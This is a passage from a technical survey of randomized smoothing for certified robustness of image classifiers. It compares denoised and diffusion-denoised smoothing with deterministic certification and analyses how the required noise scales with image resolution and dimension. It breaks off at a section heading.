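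They presented the experiment as a sign of difficulty, since no method reached the 70% accuracy they considered acceptable for security-critical tasks. But smoothing outperformed the other methods in the very norm for which their theorem predicts trouble. At d = 3,072 and a radius of 2/255, the required σ is still small enough to leave the image clear to the classifier.

Certified accuracy also depends heavily on training. The 2019 network, trained only with noise, certifies between 42% and 61% of images at this radius with σ = 0.25, or about 47% by linear interpolation. Training against attacks raised this by roughly 15 percentage points with half the noise.

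### Removing the noise before classifying

A base classifier trained on noisy images has to learn both to handle noise and to tell classes apart. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a separate network, the denoiser, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The existing proof of the certificate still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier.

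In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, and their training covers a wide range of noise levels. The procedure for one noisy copy is:

1. Find the step of the diffusion process whose ratio of noise to image matches σ.
2. Scale the noisy copy to the brightness range that the model expects at that step.
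3. Let the model predict the noise, and subtract the whole prediction at once.
4. Classify the cleaned image.

Running the diffusion process through all its steps would be slower, and errors would build up along the way.

A denoiser cannot bring back details that the noise has erased. What it adds is knowledge of what images look like, which it can learn without class labels. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, work out what remains wrong with its output. If the noise vector is σ times a standard Gaussian vector u, and the model predicts û instead of u, the cleaned image is

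x + σ(u − û).

The same prediction error thus does more damage at a larger σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average distance between the original and the denoised image grew with σ, both in l_2 and in a measure of perceived similarity. The classifier then receives images unlike those in its training set. Carlini and colleagues had fine-tuned classifiers on denoised images to reduce this problem. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune on harder ones. They change each random noise draw in the direction that most increases the classification error, then denoise the image and train on it.

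### What diffusion denoisers achieve

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives figures for the method of Carlini and colleagues without fine-tuning for noise. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser has 50 million parameters and the classifier, a vision transformer, has 87 million, compared with about 1.7 million for a ResNet-110.

| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 (2.3/255) | 1.0 (4.6/255) | 1.5 (6.9/255) | 1.75 (8.05/255) |
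|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0 |
| 1.00 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 7.3% |

Clean accuracy is about 10 points higher than the 2019 network's at σ = 0.25 and 7 points higher at σ = 0.50. At σ = 1.00 it is only 1 point higher, and the certified accuracies are slightly lower than in 2019. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, which lowers the cap to 3.2σ but makes little difference at these radii. For small images under heavy noise, a far larger system without fine-tuning did no better than a small network trained on noise. At about 8/255, the larger system certified fewer images than the classifier that always answers "dog".

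With fine-tuning, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 75.2% clean accuracy using a ResNet-110 behind the same kind of denoiser, with 62.8% certified at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0. They tested σ of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, but the figure for radius 1.0 comes from σ = 0.50 or higher because σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius that large. The 2019 network at σ = 0.50 had 66% clean accuracy and certified 43% and 22% at those radii. The new results come from 500 test images, so they are uncertain by about 4 points either way.

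At small radii, denoising is not clearly the best approach. Hedayatnia and colleagues list 63.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 80.1% clean accuracy for the adversarially trained classifiers that Salman and colleagues published in 2019. Architecture also affects accuracy. With plain noise training and no denoiser, a small vision transformer in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* has 81.6% clean accuracy at σ ≈ 0.25, compared with 77% for the ResNet-110.

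The gains on ImageNet are larger and persist at σ = 1.00. Both newer systems in the next table use a denoiser with 552 million parameters. The classifier has 305 million parameters in the figures from Sun and colleagues and 87 million in those from Hedayatnia and colleagues. A dash marks a value missing from the source.

| σ | Source | Clean accuracy | 0.5 (0.33/255) | 1.0 (0.66/255) | 1.5 (0.99/255) | 2.0 (1.3/255) | 3.0 (1.97/255) |
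|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Sun and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Cohen and colleagues | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| 1.00 | Sun and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | – |
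| 1.00 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68% | – | – | – | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures could be off by 9 or 10 points. Even so, the improvement since 2019 is too large to be due to chance. Their clean accuracy of 68% at σ = 1.00 is about what the 2019 network reached at σ = 0.25.

The best σ also differs from image to image, so using a single noise level for the whole test set loses some achievable accuracy. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt the denoising to each input in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. They treat the diffusion process as a long sequence of noisy steps, each guided by the results of earlier steps, and certify the sequence as a whole. They report gains in both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

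These gains require more computing time. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on one graphics card to process 10,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion-denoised smoothing took 8.5 times as long as ordinary smoothing on ImageNet.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports stronger certificates than standard smoothing from a single run of the network, but its figures do not belong in this comparison. The method replaces the network's response to noise with a linear approximation and samples from the approximate model. Its confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, so it is not a lower bound on the real classifier's p_A.

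### Deterministic certificates at the same budgets

Deterministic methods certify l_∞ budgets without adding noise. The simplest is interval bound propagation (IBP). It gives every pixel the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit of the network can take. IBP certifies the image if the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case.

The linear classifier again explains the difference. Changing every coordinate by up to ε can move w·x + b by at most ε·‖w‖₁, so the exact l_∞ distance to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁, and IBP finds it. Smoothing certifies |w·x + b|/(‖w‖₂√d). The two agree if all weights have the same magnitude. If the classifier uses only 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates, with equal weights, the exact distance is √(3,072/100) ≈ 5.5 times the distance smoothing certifies. Smoothing uses only the vote share,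 so its certificate must also hold for a classifier that is sensitive to every pixel. Deterministic methods can use the weights, and training can shape them to make the bounds small.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results for several deterministic methods on CIFAR-10. STAPS and SABR combine interval bounds with adversarial training. The next table compares them with smoothing.

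| l_∞ budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Smoothing, σ = 0.12, Blum and colleagues | 78.8% | 62.6% |
| 2/255 | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues | 86.6% | at least 57.0% |
| 2/255 | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, fine-tuned, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | at least 62.8% |
| 2/255 | STAPS | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.5% | 62.6% |
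| 8/255 | Smoothing, σ = 1.00, Cohen and colleagues | 47% | at most 14% |
| 8/255 | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 1.00, Sun and colleagues | 48.0% | about 7% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.9% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.0% | 35.3% |

The "at least" entries use the results at an l_2 radius of 0.5, slightly more than 2/255 requires.

At 2/255 the two approaches perform about equally well, although smoothing can reach much higher clean accuracy if it certifies fewer images. At 8/255 the deterministic methods certify several times as many images as smoothing at about the same clean accuracy. The larger budget also reduces their clean accuracy, with SABR's falling from 79.5% to 52.0%, but they keep most of their certificates, while the smoothed classifiers in the table lose nearly all of theirs.

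The true gap at 8/255 is probably wider, because the deterministic figures are for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits 8/255 on CIFAR-10 from its comparison because Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. ReLU networks have also improved. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images while keeping its interval bounds tight. They report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

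Smoothing has the advantage of a larger model and more data in this comparison. Melis and colleagues use a seven-layer convolutional network, while the denoised system without fine-tuning has 137 million parameters and starts from pretrained parts. Sun and colleagues note that deterministic methods scale poorly to large models. But a smoothing certificate can be false, usually with a probability of 0.1%. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz-based networks to a billion parameters, considers even this rate too high for security-critical uses.

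The comparison changes for larger images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* tests ReLU networks on ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, with a budget of 1/255. Smoothing works on full-size ImageNet images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues use it to certify 56% of their 100 images at 0.99/255.

Deterministic l_2 certificates also shrink by a factor of √d when converted to l_∞. BRONet-L, a Lipschitz-based network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, has 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certifies 42.5% of images at an l_2 radius of 0.42, which converts to an l_∞ radius of 1.95/255. When attacked with an l_∞ budget of 2/255, it still classified 68.8% of images correctly. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but the 26-point gap suggests that the conversion loses much of the network's actual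 l_∞ robustness.

### What better classifiers have recovered

Under the scaling law, certifying an l_∞ radius of 8/255 requires an l_2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. No training method changes these l_2 radii as long as the certificate uses only vote shares under Gaussian noise. Training, denoisers and larger models can only raise z at a given σ.

Over about six years, the radius at which a similar share of images can be certified doubled on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at radius 1.5 in 2019, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified the same share at radius 3.0 in 2025. On CIFAR-10, the certified share went from 43% at radius 0.5 to 46.6% at radius 1.0.

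For an l_∞ budget of 8/255, CIFAR-10 needs a further factor of 1.7 and ImageNet a further factor of 4. With 10,000 noisy copies, the ImageNet target would require a σ of at least 3.8 even if every copy were classified correctly, but the largest σ tested in these experiments was 1.00. In the work of Hedayatnia and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 79% to 68% when σ doubled from 0.50 to 1.00, and reaching 3.8 would take almost two more doublings.

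## Does higher resolution offset the extra noise?

To certify the same l_∞ radius, an ImageNet input needs seven times the noise level of a CIFAR-10 image, because √d is seven times as large. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on what the extra pixels contain. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a classifier can average some of the noise away, and it can remove more when an object covers more pixels.

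### Averaging blocks of pixels

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of a hummingbird at 56×56 and 224×224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the larger picture but not in the smaller one.

They then prove a version of this for images whose sides differ by a factor of two. A small image counts as the low-resolution version of a large one if each of its pixels is the average of a 2×2 block in the large one. Given any smoothed classifier for small images, they construct one for large images that returns the same class on every such pair and has twice the certified l_2 radius:

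1. Let σ be the noise level of the small-image classifier. Add noise with standard deviation 2σ to every coordinate of the large image.
2. Average each 2×2 block, separately for each colour. The sum of four independent draws has a standard deviation of 4σ, so their average has a standard deviation of σ.
3. The result has exactly the distribution of the small image with noise σ. Give it to the small-image base classifier, which returns each class with the same probability as before. The confidence factor z is therefore unchanged.
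4. The certified radius is the noise level times z, which is now 2σz.

The same proof works for s×s blocks. Averaging s² draws divides the standard deviation by s, so both σ and the l_2 radius can be s times as large. The number of coordinates grows by a factor of s², so √d grows by a factor of s and the l_∞ radius σz/√d stays constant. For finite p above 2, the l_p radius grows by a factor of s^(2/p), which is exactly enough to protect against the same change per pixel.

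The table applies this to a classifier that is right on 90% of noisy copies of a 32×32 image at σ = 0.5.

| Image side | σ | Noise after averaging to 32×32 | l_2 radius | l_∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.9/255 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 2.9/255 |
| 224 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.9/255 |

Averaging pixels makes the largest noise levels in the scaling law seem less prohibitive. Certifying 8/255 on an ImageNet input at p_A = 0.9 takes σ = 9.5. Averaging 7×7 blocks reduces the noise to σ = 1.36 on a 32×32 thumbnail, the same level a CIFAR-10 image needs to certify 8/255. That is still a lot of noise for a thumbnail, since the 2019 CIFAR-10 network classified only 47% of images correctly at σ = 1.00.

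The theorem guarantees only that a classifier can do at least as well on a large image as on its small version. Averaging the noisy large image gives the same distribution as shrinking the clean image and then adding less noise, so the constructed classifier uses no detail that the small version lacks. A network trained on the large noisy images might use some of that detail and do better, by an amount that depends on the images and the task.

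### Evidence from image generators

The same effect matters for diffusion models, because the strongest noise used in training has to wipe out the image. If larger images tolerate more noise, a noise range chosen for small images will leave too much of a large one visible. *Relay Diffusion* (2023) reports that noise suitable for corrupting 64×64 images can fail to corrupt 256×256 ones.

The usual correction follows from the averaging argument. *Simple diffusion* (2023) calculates that averaging s×s blocks raises the ratio of image to noise by a factor of s, and it accordingly increases the noise for images larger than 64×64. *Edify Image* (2024) does the same calculation for 2×2 blocks. *Fractals made Practical* (2026) derives a matching correction from the variance of image patches, without relying on the network's averaging layers.

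Experiments support the direction of the correction more clearly than its size. *On the Importance of Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2023) found that the best noise schedule becomes noisier as images grow, and attributes this to redundancy among pixels. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) derives its correction for an image in which every pixel has the same value, an assumption it acknowledges is unrealistic. People who compared the resulting pictures strongly preferred a correction factor above 1.5 but had weaker preferences among larger values. According to *NoiseShift* (2025), the image generator Flux-Dev adjusts its noise to the image size, while Stable Diffusion 3 uses one schedule for all resolutions.

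*Relay Diffusion* finds that higher resolution raises the ratio of image to noise in the low frequencies, meaning the gradual changes across a picture. Averaging neighbouring pixels cannot protect a feature one pixel wide, because no neighbour repeats it. An image generator can add such features back later from what it has learned about images in general, but a classifier may need them to tell two classes apart.

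### Enlarged and shrunken CIFAR-10 images

Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 48×48 and 64×64 pixels. They raised σ in proportion to the side length, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, which keeps σ/√d constant. They also scaled the l_2 radius used in their adversarial training, from 0.435 to 0.6525 and 0.87, and trained and certified a ResNet-110 for each size, as in their test at 2/255. The three curves of certified accuracy against l_∞ radius were similar.

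Blum and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, which suggests that the l_∞ radius should be proportional to σ/√d. But the experiment holds this ratio constant, so it cannot show what happens when the ratio changes. The design also guarantees part of the agreement, because sampling caps the certified l_2 radius at 3.81σ. All three curves must therefore drop to zero at an l_∞ radius of 2.1/255, whatever the networks have learned.

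Enlarging an image adds coordinates but no information, and a network could undo it by averaging. The averaging argument therefore predicts similar curves, and the experiment shows that ordinary training can exploit the redundancy. Between the smallest and largest size, the noise per coordinate doubled and the noise vector became four times as long, yet certified accuracy hardly changed. This fits poorly with the paper's warning that the required noise will eventually dominate the useful information in images. Photographs taken at a higher resolution differ from enlarged images because their extra pixels contain new detail.

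Kumar and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16×16 and 8×8 pixels, added noise at the reduced size, and then repeated pixels to get back to 32×32 so that the same ResNet-110 architecture could classify every version. They trained a new network for each size and noise level and reported the median certified radius over 500 test images. At a constant σ of 0.12, the certified l_p radii for p above 2 rose with resolution, even though the formula for them divides by d^(1/2−1/p), which also grows with resolution.

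At constant σ, the l_∞ radius stays the same only if z doubles whenever the side of the image doubles. For a linear classifier that depends only on block averages, z does double, because averaging halves the remaining noise and z is inversely proportional to that noise. So if the radius rises with resolution, averaging can't be the only cause. Another likely cause is that an 8×8 image lacks details that the classifier needs even without noise.

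Kumar and colleagues tested these networks with σ of 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 at each image size. The highest noise level at which the networks could still certify the median image was 0.12 for 8×8 pixels, 0.25 for 16×16 and 0.50 for 32×32. By this measure, noise tolerance doubled each time the side length doubled, as the averaging argument predicts. The measure is coarse because the tested levels differ by factors of about two.

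### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues call the comparison of rescaled images artificial, and they also compare two real datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With σ = 0.25 for both, the median l_2 radius was not much larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. For higher p, the certified radius therefore fell from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet almost as much as the formula would predict if z stayed the same.

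Interpolating between the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 for σ = 0.25 gives a median l_2 radius of about 0.39 for CIFAR-10 and 0.47 for ImageNet. Dividing by √d converts these to l_∞ radii of 1.8/255 and 0.31/255. The l_∞ radius is about six times smaller for ImageNet, and it would be seven times smaller if the l_2 radii were equal.

Kumar and colleagues explain that people typically use high-resolution datasets for tasks they could not do accurately at low resolution. Many ImageNet classes differ only in small features, and a classifier loses these features if it averages 7×7 blocks of pixels.

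However, the comparison changes more than the resolution. The datasets have different classes and training images, and the networks have different architectures. The comparison also keeps σ at 0.25, whereas the averaging argument calls for a σ seven times as large on ImageNet, or 1.75. The highest σ in the 2019 experiments was 1.00, which averaging would reduce to 0.14 on a thumbnail. At σ = 1.00, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 44%, compared with 83% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12. Most of that gap is probably because ImageNet is the harder task, but some of it came from the classifiers of the time, since a denoiser and fine-tuning later raised the ImageNet accuracy to 68%.

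Image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, allows a comparison of resolutions on the same pictures. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) added noise to full-size pictures and then ran the network at full, half or quarter scale. They used Cityscapes, which contains street scenes of 1,024×2,048 pixels, and Pascal Context, which contains varied photographs that they resized to 480×480. The table gives the per-pixel accuracy on 100 images from each dataset. The rows with noise are certified results, and those without are for an ordinary network.

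| Dataset | σ | Full scale | Half scale | Quarter scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | no noise | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Cityscapes | 0.33 | 78% | 87% | 84% |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 34% | 86% | 82% |
| Pascal Context | no noise | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 55% | 48% | 33% |
| Pascal Context | 0.33 | 46% | 50% | 34% |
| Pascal Context | 0.50 | 17% | 36% | 23% |

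Fischer and colleagues describe shrinking the images as a natural denoising step. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.50, it raises accuracy from 34% to 86%. They trained the networks at σ = 0.25, which is also the noise level that remains after 2×2 averaging of noise at σ = 0.50. The low accuracy at full scale may therefore come more from unfamiliar noise than from a real limit of larger images, and a network trained at σ = 0.50 might have avoided it.

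Even without noise, the detail lost by shrinking images to quarter scale lowers the score by 18 points on Pascal Context but only 4 on Cityscapes. At σ = 0.25, full scale still works best on Pascal Context, although the noise is strongest at that scale.

The l_∞ certificates are still small. A Cityscapes image has 6.3 million coordinates, so the certified l_2 radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.50 corresponds to an l_∞ radius of only 0.03/255.

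### Adding pixels that say nothing about the class

An image can also grow by showing more of the object's surroundings. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, isolated this case by placing CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background pictures. The CIFAR-10 images stayed at 32×32 pixels, while the whole input grew to as much as 96×96. The table shows the clean accuracy of ordinary Gaussian smoothing on 200 test images, averaged over three training runs.

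| Input side | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.6% | 63.6% | 48.0% |
| 48 | 71.6% | 64.3% | 42.5% |
| 64 | 71.6% | 63.0% | 41.3% |
| 96 | 65.3% | 56.6% | 33.8% |

At the two lower noise levels, the background hardly affects accuracy up to a side of 64. But at the same σ and p_A, the certified l_∞ radius for a side of 64 is half the radius for a side of 32, because √d is twice as large.

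Restoring the radius means doubling σ. In the benchmark of Lyu and colleagues, going from side 32 at σ = 0.50 to side 64 at σ = 1.00 lowers clean accuracy from 63.6% to 41.3%. Starting from σ = 0.25, the same step lowers it by 7.6 points. Blum and colleagues also doubled both the side and σ, from a lower starting level, and lost almost no accuracy. Their object grew with the image, so the network could average over four times as many pixels. In the benchmark of Lyu and colleagues, the object still covers 32×32 pixels, each with twice the noise.

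### How many coordinates separate the classes?

A two-class linear classifier shows exactly how the certificate depends on this. Suppose the average images of the two classes differ by a in k of the d coordinates and agree in the rest. The classifier adds up those k coordinates, with signs where needed, and puts its threshold halfway between the averages. The input is an image equal to one of the averages.

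- *The true l_∞ radius is a/2.* To reach the threshold, an adversary must change the total by ka/2. Changing each of the k coordinates by a/2 does this, and no smaller limit per coordinate is enough. The other coordinates make no difference.
- *The l_2 distance to the threshold is (a/2)√k.* For a linear classifier, smoothing certifies exactly this distance at every noise level, apart from sampling error.
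- *The certified l_∞ radius is (a/2)√(k/d).* This is the l_2 distance divided by √d.

With a = 0.2, the true l_∞ radius is 0.1 for every k. Smoothing certifies the full radius when k = d but only 0.025 when k = d/16, because its certificate must also hold for classifiers that use every coordinate.

A related limit applies to every base classifier and every σ. If smoothing correctly certifies two images from different classes, their certified balls cannot overlap. For an l_∞ budget of ε, each ball has an l_2 radius of at least ε√d, so the images must be at least 2ε√d apart. At ε = 8/255, this distance is 3.5 for CIFAR-10 and 24.3 for ImageNet.

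Two valid images can differ by at most 1 in any coordinate, so the ImageNet pair must differ in at least 593 coordinates and the CIFAR-10 pair in at least 13. If each of the differing coordinates changes by a more typical 0.2, the images must differ in almost a tenth of all coordinates at either size.

Increasing d therefore makes robustness harder to certify when the difference between the classes does not spread proportionally over the new coordinates. The next table compares three ways of making the sides of an image seven times as long in the linear example, while a stays fixed.

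| What happens to the difference between the classes | k | d | Certified l_∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| It covers the same share of a larger image | 49 times | 49 times | unchanged |
| It follows an outline of constant pixel width | 7 times | 49 times | 0.38 times |
| It stays the same while background is added | unchanged | 49 times | 0.14 times |

Fine differences between images count too. A fine texture that covers a whole animal spreads over as many coordinates as a flat colour does, so its l_2 distance grows just as fast with resolution, even though averaging blocks of pixels would erase the texture.

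Real photographs combine these cases. At higher resolution, a bird's body and colouring cover more pixels, and so does the sky behind it. When the task concerns one feature, the part of the image that matters can be very small. Lyu and colleagues also tested classifiers on whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces, cropped to 160×160 pixels. With σ = 0.50, ordinary smoothing was right on 91.0% of the clean images but certified only 45.0% at an l_∞ radius of 0.004, about 1/255. At this image size, certifying even that small a radius requires the classifier to be right on 98.7% of noisy copies.

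## Which methods change the scaling, and what do they assume?

The lower bounds on smoothing noise assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities at the input and must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities. They also assume that the noise covers all d coordinates and, in most of the theorems, that it has the same distribution at every input. The bounds don't apply to a method that drops one of these assumptions, but its noise may still have to grow with d for another reason. For p above 2, such a method may lower the exponent 1/2 − 1/p in the scaling law, only the constant in front, or neither.

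### Adding the gradient

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues proposed measuring how the class probabilities change around the image as well as their values at the image. Gaussian smoothing makes these probabilities so smooth that their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere. Knowing all the derivatives at the image would therefore be enough to work out exactly which perturbations change the prediction, in any norm. They conclude that the impossibility results for class probabilities cannot extend to certificates that use higher-order information.

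Their practical method uses only the first derivative, the gradient of p_A. The certified distance in a given direction then depends on p_A, the length of the gradient and the angle between the gradient and that direction. Two extreme cases show how much the gradient can add:

- *The gradient has its greatest possible length.* For a given p_A this is φ(z)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, and only a half-space classifier reaches it. The measurements then identify the classifier completely. If it depends on a single coordinate, the certified l_∞ radius is σz instead of σz/√d.
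- *The gradient is zero.* The worst-case classifier now returns the top class between two parallel surfaces, one on each side of the image. At p_A = 0.9 they are 1.64σ away, compared with 1.28σ for the half-space, so the radius rises by 28%. At p_A = 0.99 it rises by 11%. The surfaces can lie perpendicular to a flat perturbation, so the l_∞ radius still shrinks as 1/√d.

Most networks fall between these extremes. Some flat perturbation is always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and unless the gradient has its maximum length, the certified distance in that direction is a fixed multiple of σ. First-order information therefore generally improves the constant, and changes the exponent only for classifiers that are almost linear and use few coordinates.

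The gradient is also hard to estimate. The simplest method adds up the noise vectors of all noisy copies that get the top class and divides the sum by nσ², where n is the total number of copies. For an ImageNet input with p_A = 0.9 and 100,000 copies, the sampling error has a length of about 1.16/σ, while the true gradient has a length of at most 0.18/σ. Mohapatra and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating only the few quantities the certificate needs.

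The reported gains from using gradients are large for l_1 perturbations and for l_2 perturbations of a single colour channel, but smaller for general l_2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the l_∞ radii also improve. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* describes the practical gain for l_2 and l_∞ as relatively marginal and notes that achieving it takes many samples.

### Sampling from a second noise distribution

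Double sampling measures the top class's vote share under two noise distributions, so the certificate has to hold only for base classifiers that match both shares. In principle, this can make the certificate exact. With two classes, the second distribution would have to cover precisely the region that the base classifier assigns to one of them, but nobody knows that region for a neural network.

The method's main theorem uses a variant of Gaussian noise whose density contains an extra factor ‖η‖₂^(−2k), with 2k just below d. This noise has the same root-mean-square length as Gaussian noise, σ√d, but its length varies far more. With the ImageNet settings, the length's standard deviation is about 25% of its mean, compared with 0.18% for Gaussian noise. The method's second distribution is this noise restricted to vectors of length at most T.

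The theorem requires a concentration condition. Choose a share P_con, and let T be the length that ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ stays below with probability P_con. The base classifier must return the correct class for every noise vector of length up to T, except possibly on a set of probability zero. For large enough d, the certified l_2 radius is then at least

0.02σ√d.

As d grows, σ and P_con stay fixed, and 2k stays within 30 of d. The length of the noise vector therefore grows as √d, and the l_2 radius remains a fixed fraction of that length. Dividing this radius by √d gives an l_∞ radius of 0.02σ at every image size, so σ no longer has to grow with d. For finite p above 2, the exponent of d in the required σ falls from 1/2 − 1/p to −1/p.

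A short calculation with the ImageNet settings shows where the √d comes from:

1. Nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, so T is close to σ√d for any fixed P_con.
2. The lengths of the new noise are skewed, and about 57% of its vectors are shorter than σ√d. The base classifier is therefore right on at least 57% of noisy copies.
3. A perturbation v is almost perpendicular to most noise vectors, so the squared lengths add: ‖η + v‖₂² ≈ ‖η‖₂² + ‖v‖₂². More than half of the noisy copies stay inside the ball of radius T as long as ‖v‖₂ is below about 0.29σ√d.

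The length of an ordinary Gaussian noise vector varies too little to give a certified radius that grows as √d. With P_con above one half, the same steps give a radius that grows only as d^(1/4). *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that no certification method can reach a radius of c√d, for any c > 0, without the modified noise.

The theorem's condition is stronger than its conclusion. A neural network's errors normally occupy regions with some volume, so if the error probability is zero, the ball of radius T contains no such region. The base classifier is then already robust to l_2 perturbations of about σ√d, 50 times the radius in the theorem. If two images of different classes both meet the condition, their balls cannot overlap, so the images must be at least 2σ√d apart. Valid images differ by at most √d in l_2 norm, so σ can be at most 0.5 and the theorem's l_∞ radius at most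 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

Sampling cannot confirm that a classifier meets the condition either. On an ImageNet input, 0.02σ√d is 7.8σ. Suppose the base classifier errs on a half-space that begins 7.8σ from the image. About four in 10¹⁵ Gaussian noisy copies land there, and noise vectors no longer than T reach it even more rarely. The samples would look the same with or without this half-space, but a perturbation slightly longer than 7.8σ would change the smoothed classifier's answer. With a fixed number of samples, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed a fixed multiple of σ, whatever the dimension. In the paper's own simulations, sampling error also quickly suppresses the growth with √d, although double sampling still certifies more than the standard method.

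The experiments therefore show an improvement in the constant. The next table compares the two certificates on networks trained and smoothed with the modified noise, using 100,000 samples in total for each. Consistency training penalises a network for giving different outputs on noisy copies of the same image.

| Dataset | Training | l_2 radius (l_∞ radius) | Standard certificate | Double sampling |
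|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 1.75 (8.05/255) | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 1.75 (8.05/255) | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 2.0 (1.3/255) | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 2.0 (1.3/255) | 19.1% | 22.6% |

The gain is larger on ImageNet, where base classifiers come closer to meeting the concentration condition. In a separate ImageNet test with a network trained on ordinary Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. But ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training and the standard certificate did about as well as the full new method, or slightly better. The paper suggests that training methods designed for double sampling could change this.

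### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* singles out two works that address the dimension problem itself. One uses double sampling, and the other reduces the input's dimension before smoothing.

Suppose the classifier uses only the projection of the image onto a k-dimensional subspace, and the noise also lies in that subspace. A perturbation then matters only through its own projection. For an l_∞ budget of ε, the longest possible projection is εM, where M is the largest l_1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace. The scaling law becomes

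σ ≥ εM/z.

M always lies between √k and √d. Its exact value depends on which patterns the subspace contains:

- If the projection keeps k pixel values and discards the rest, M is √k. The noise then grows with the number of values kept, whatever the size of the image.
- If the projection averages blocks of pixels, the subspace contains a pattern with the same value everywhere, and M is √d. The certificate is the same as when the base classifier does the averaging after the noise.
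- In a random subspace, a typical unit vector already has an l_1 norm of about 0.8√d when d is large. The required σ can therefore fall by at most about 20%.

Reducing the dimension changes the exponent only if the remaining patterns together occupy few coordinates. Methods that compress photographs usually keep patterns that extend over the whole image instead.

This limits what one can infer from the volume of a certified region. Xia and colleagues credit projected randomized smoothing (Pfrommer et al., 2023) with a better lower bound on this volume. Projection makes the region very long in directions the classifier ignores, but an adversary will choose a direction the classifier uses.

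An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Adding noise to the code certifies the classifier against changes in the code. A certificate for the image also requires a bound on how far an allowed perturbation of the image can move the code. If noise is added to the image before encoding, the encoder is part of the base classifier and the original scaling law applies.

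### Splitting the image into two halves

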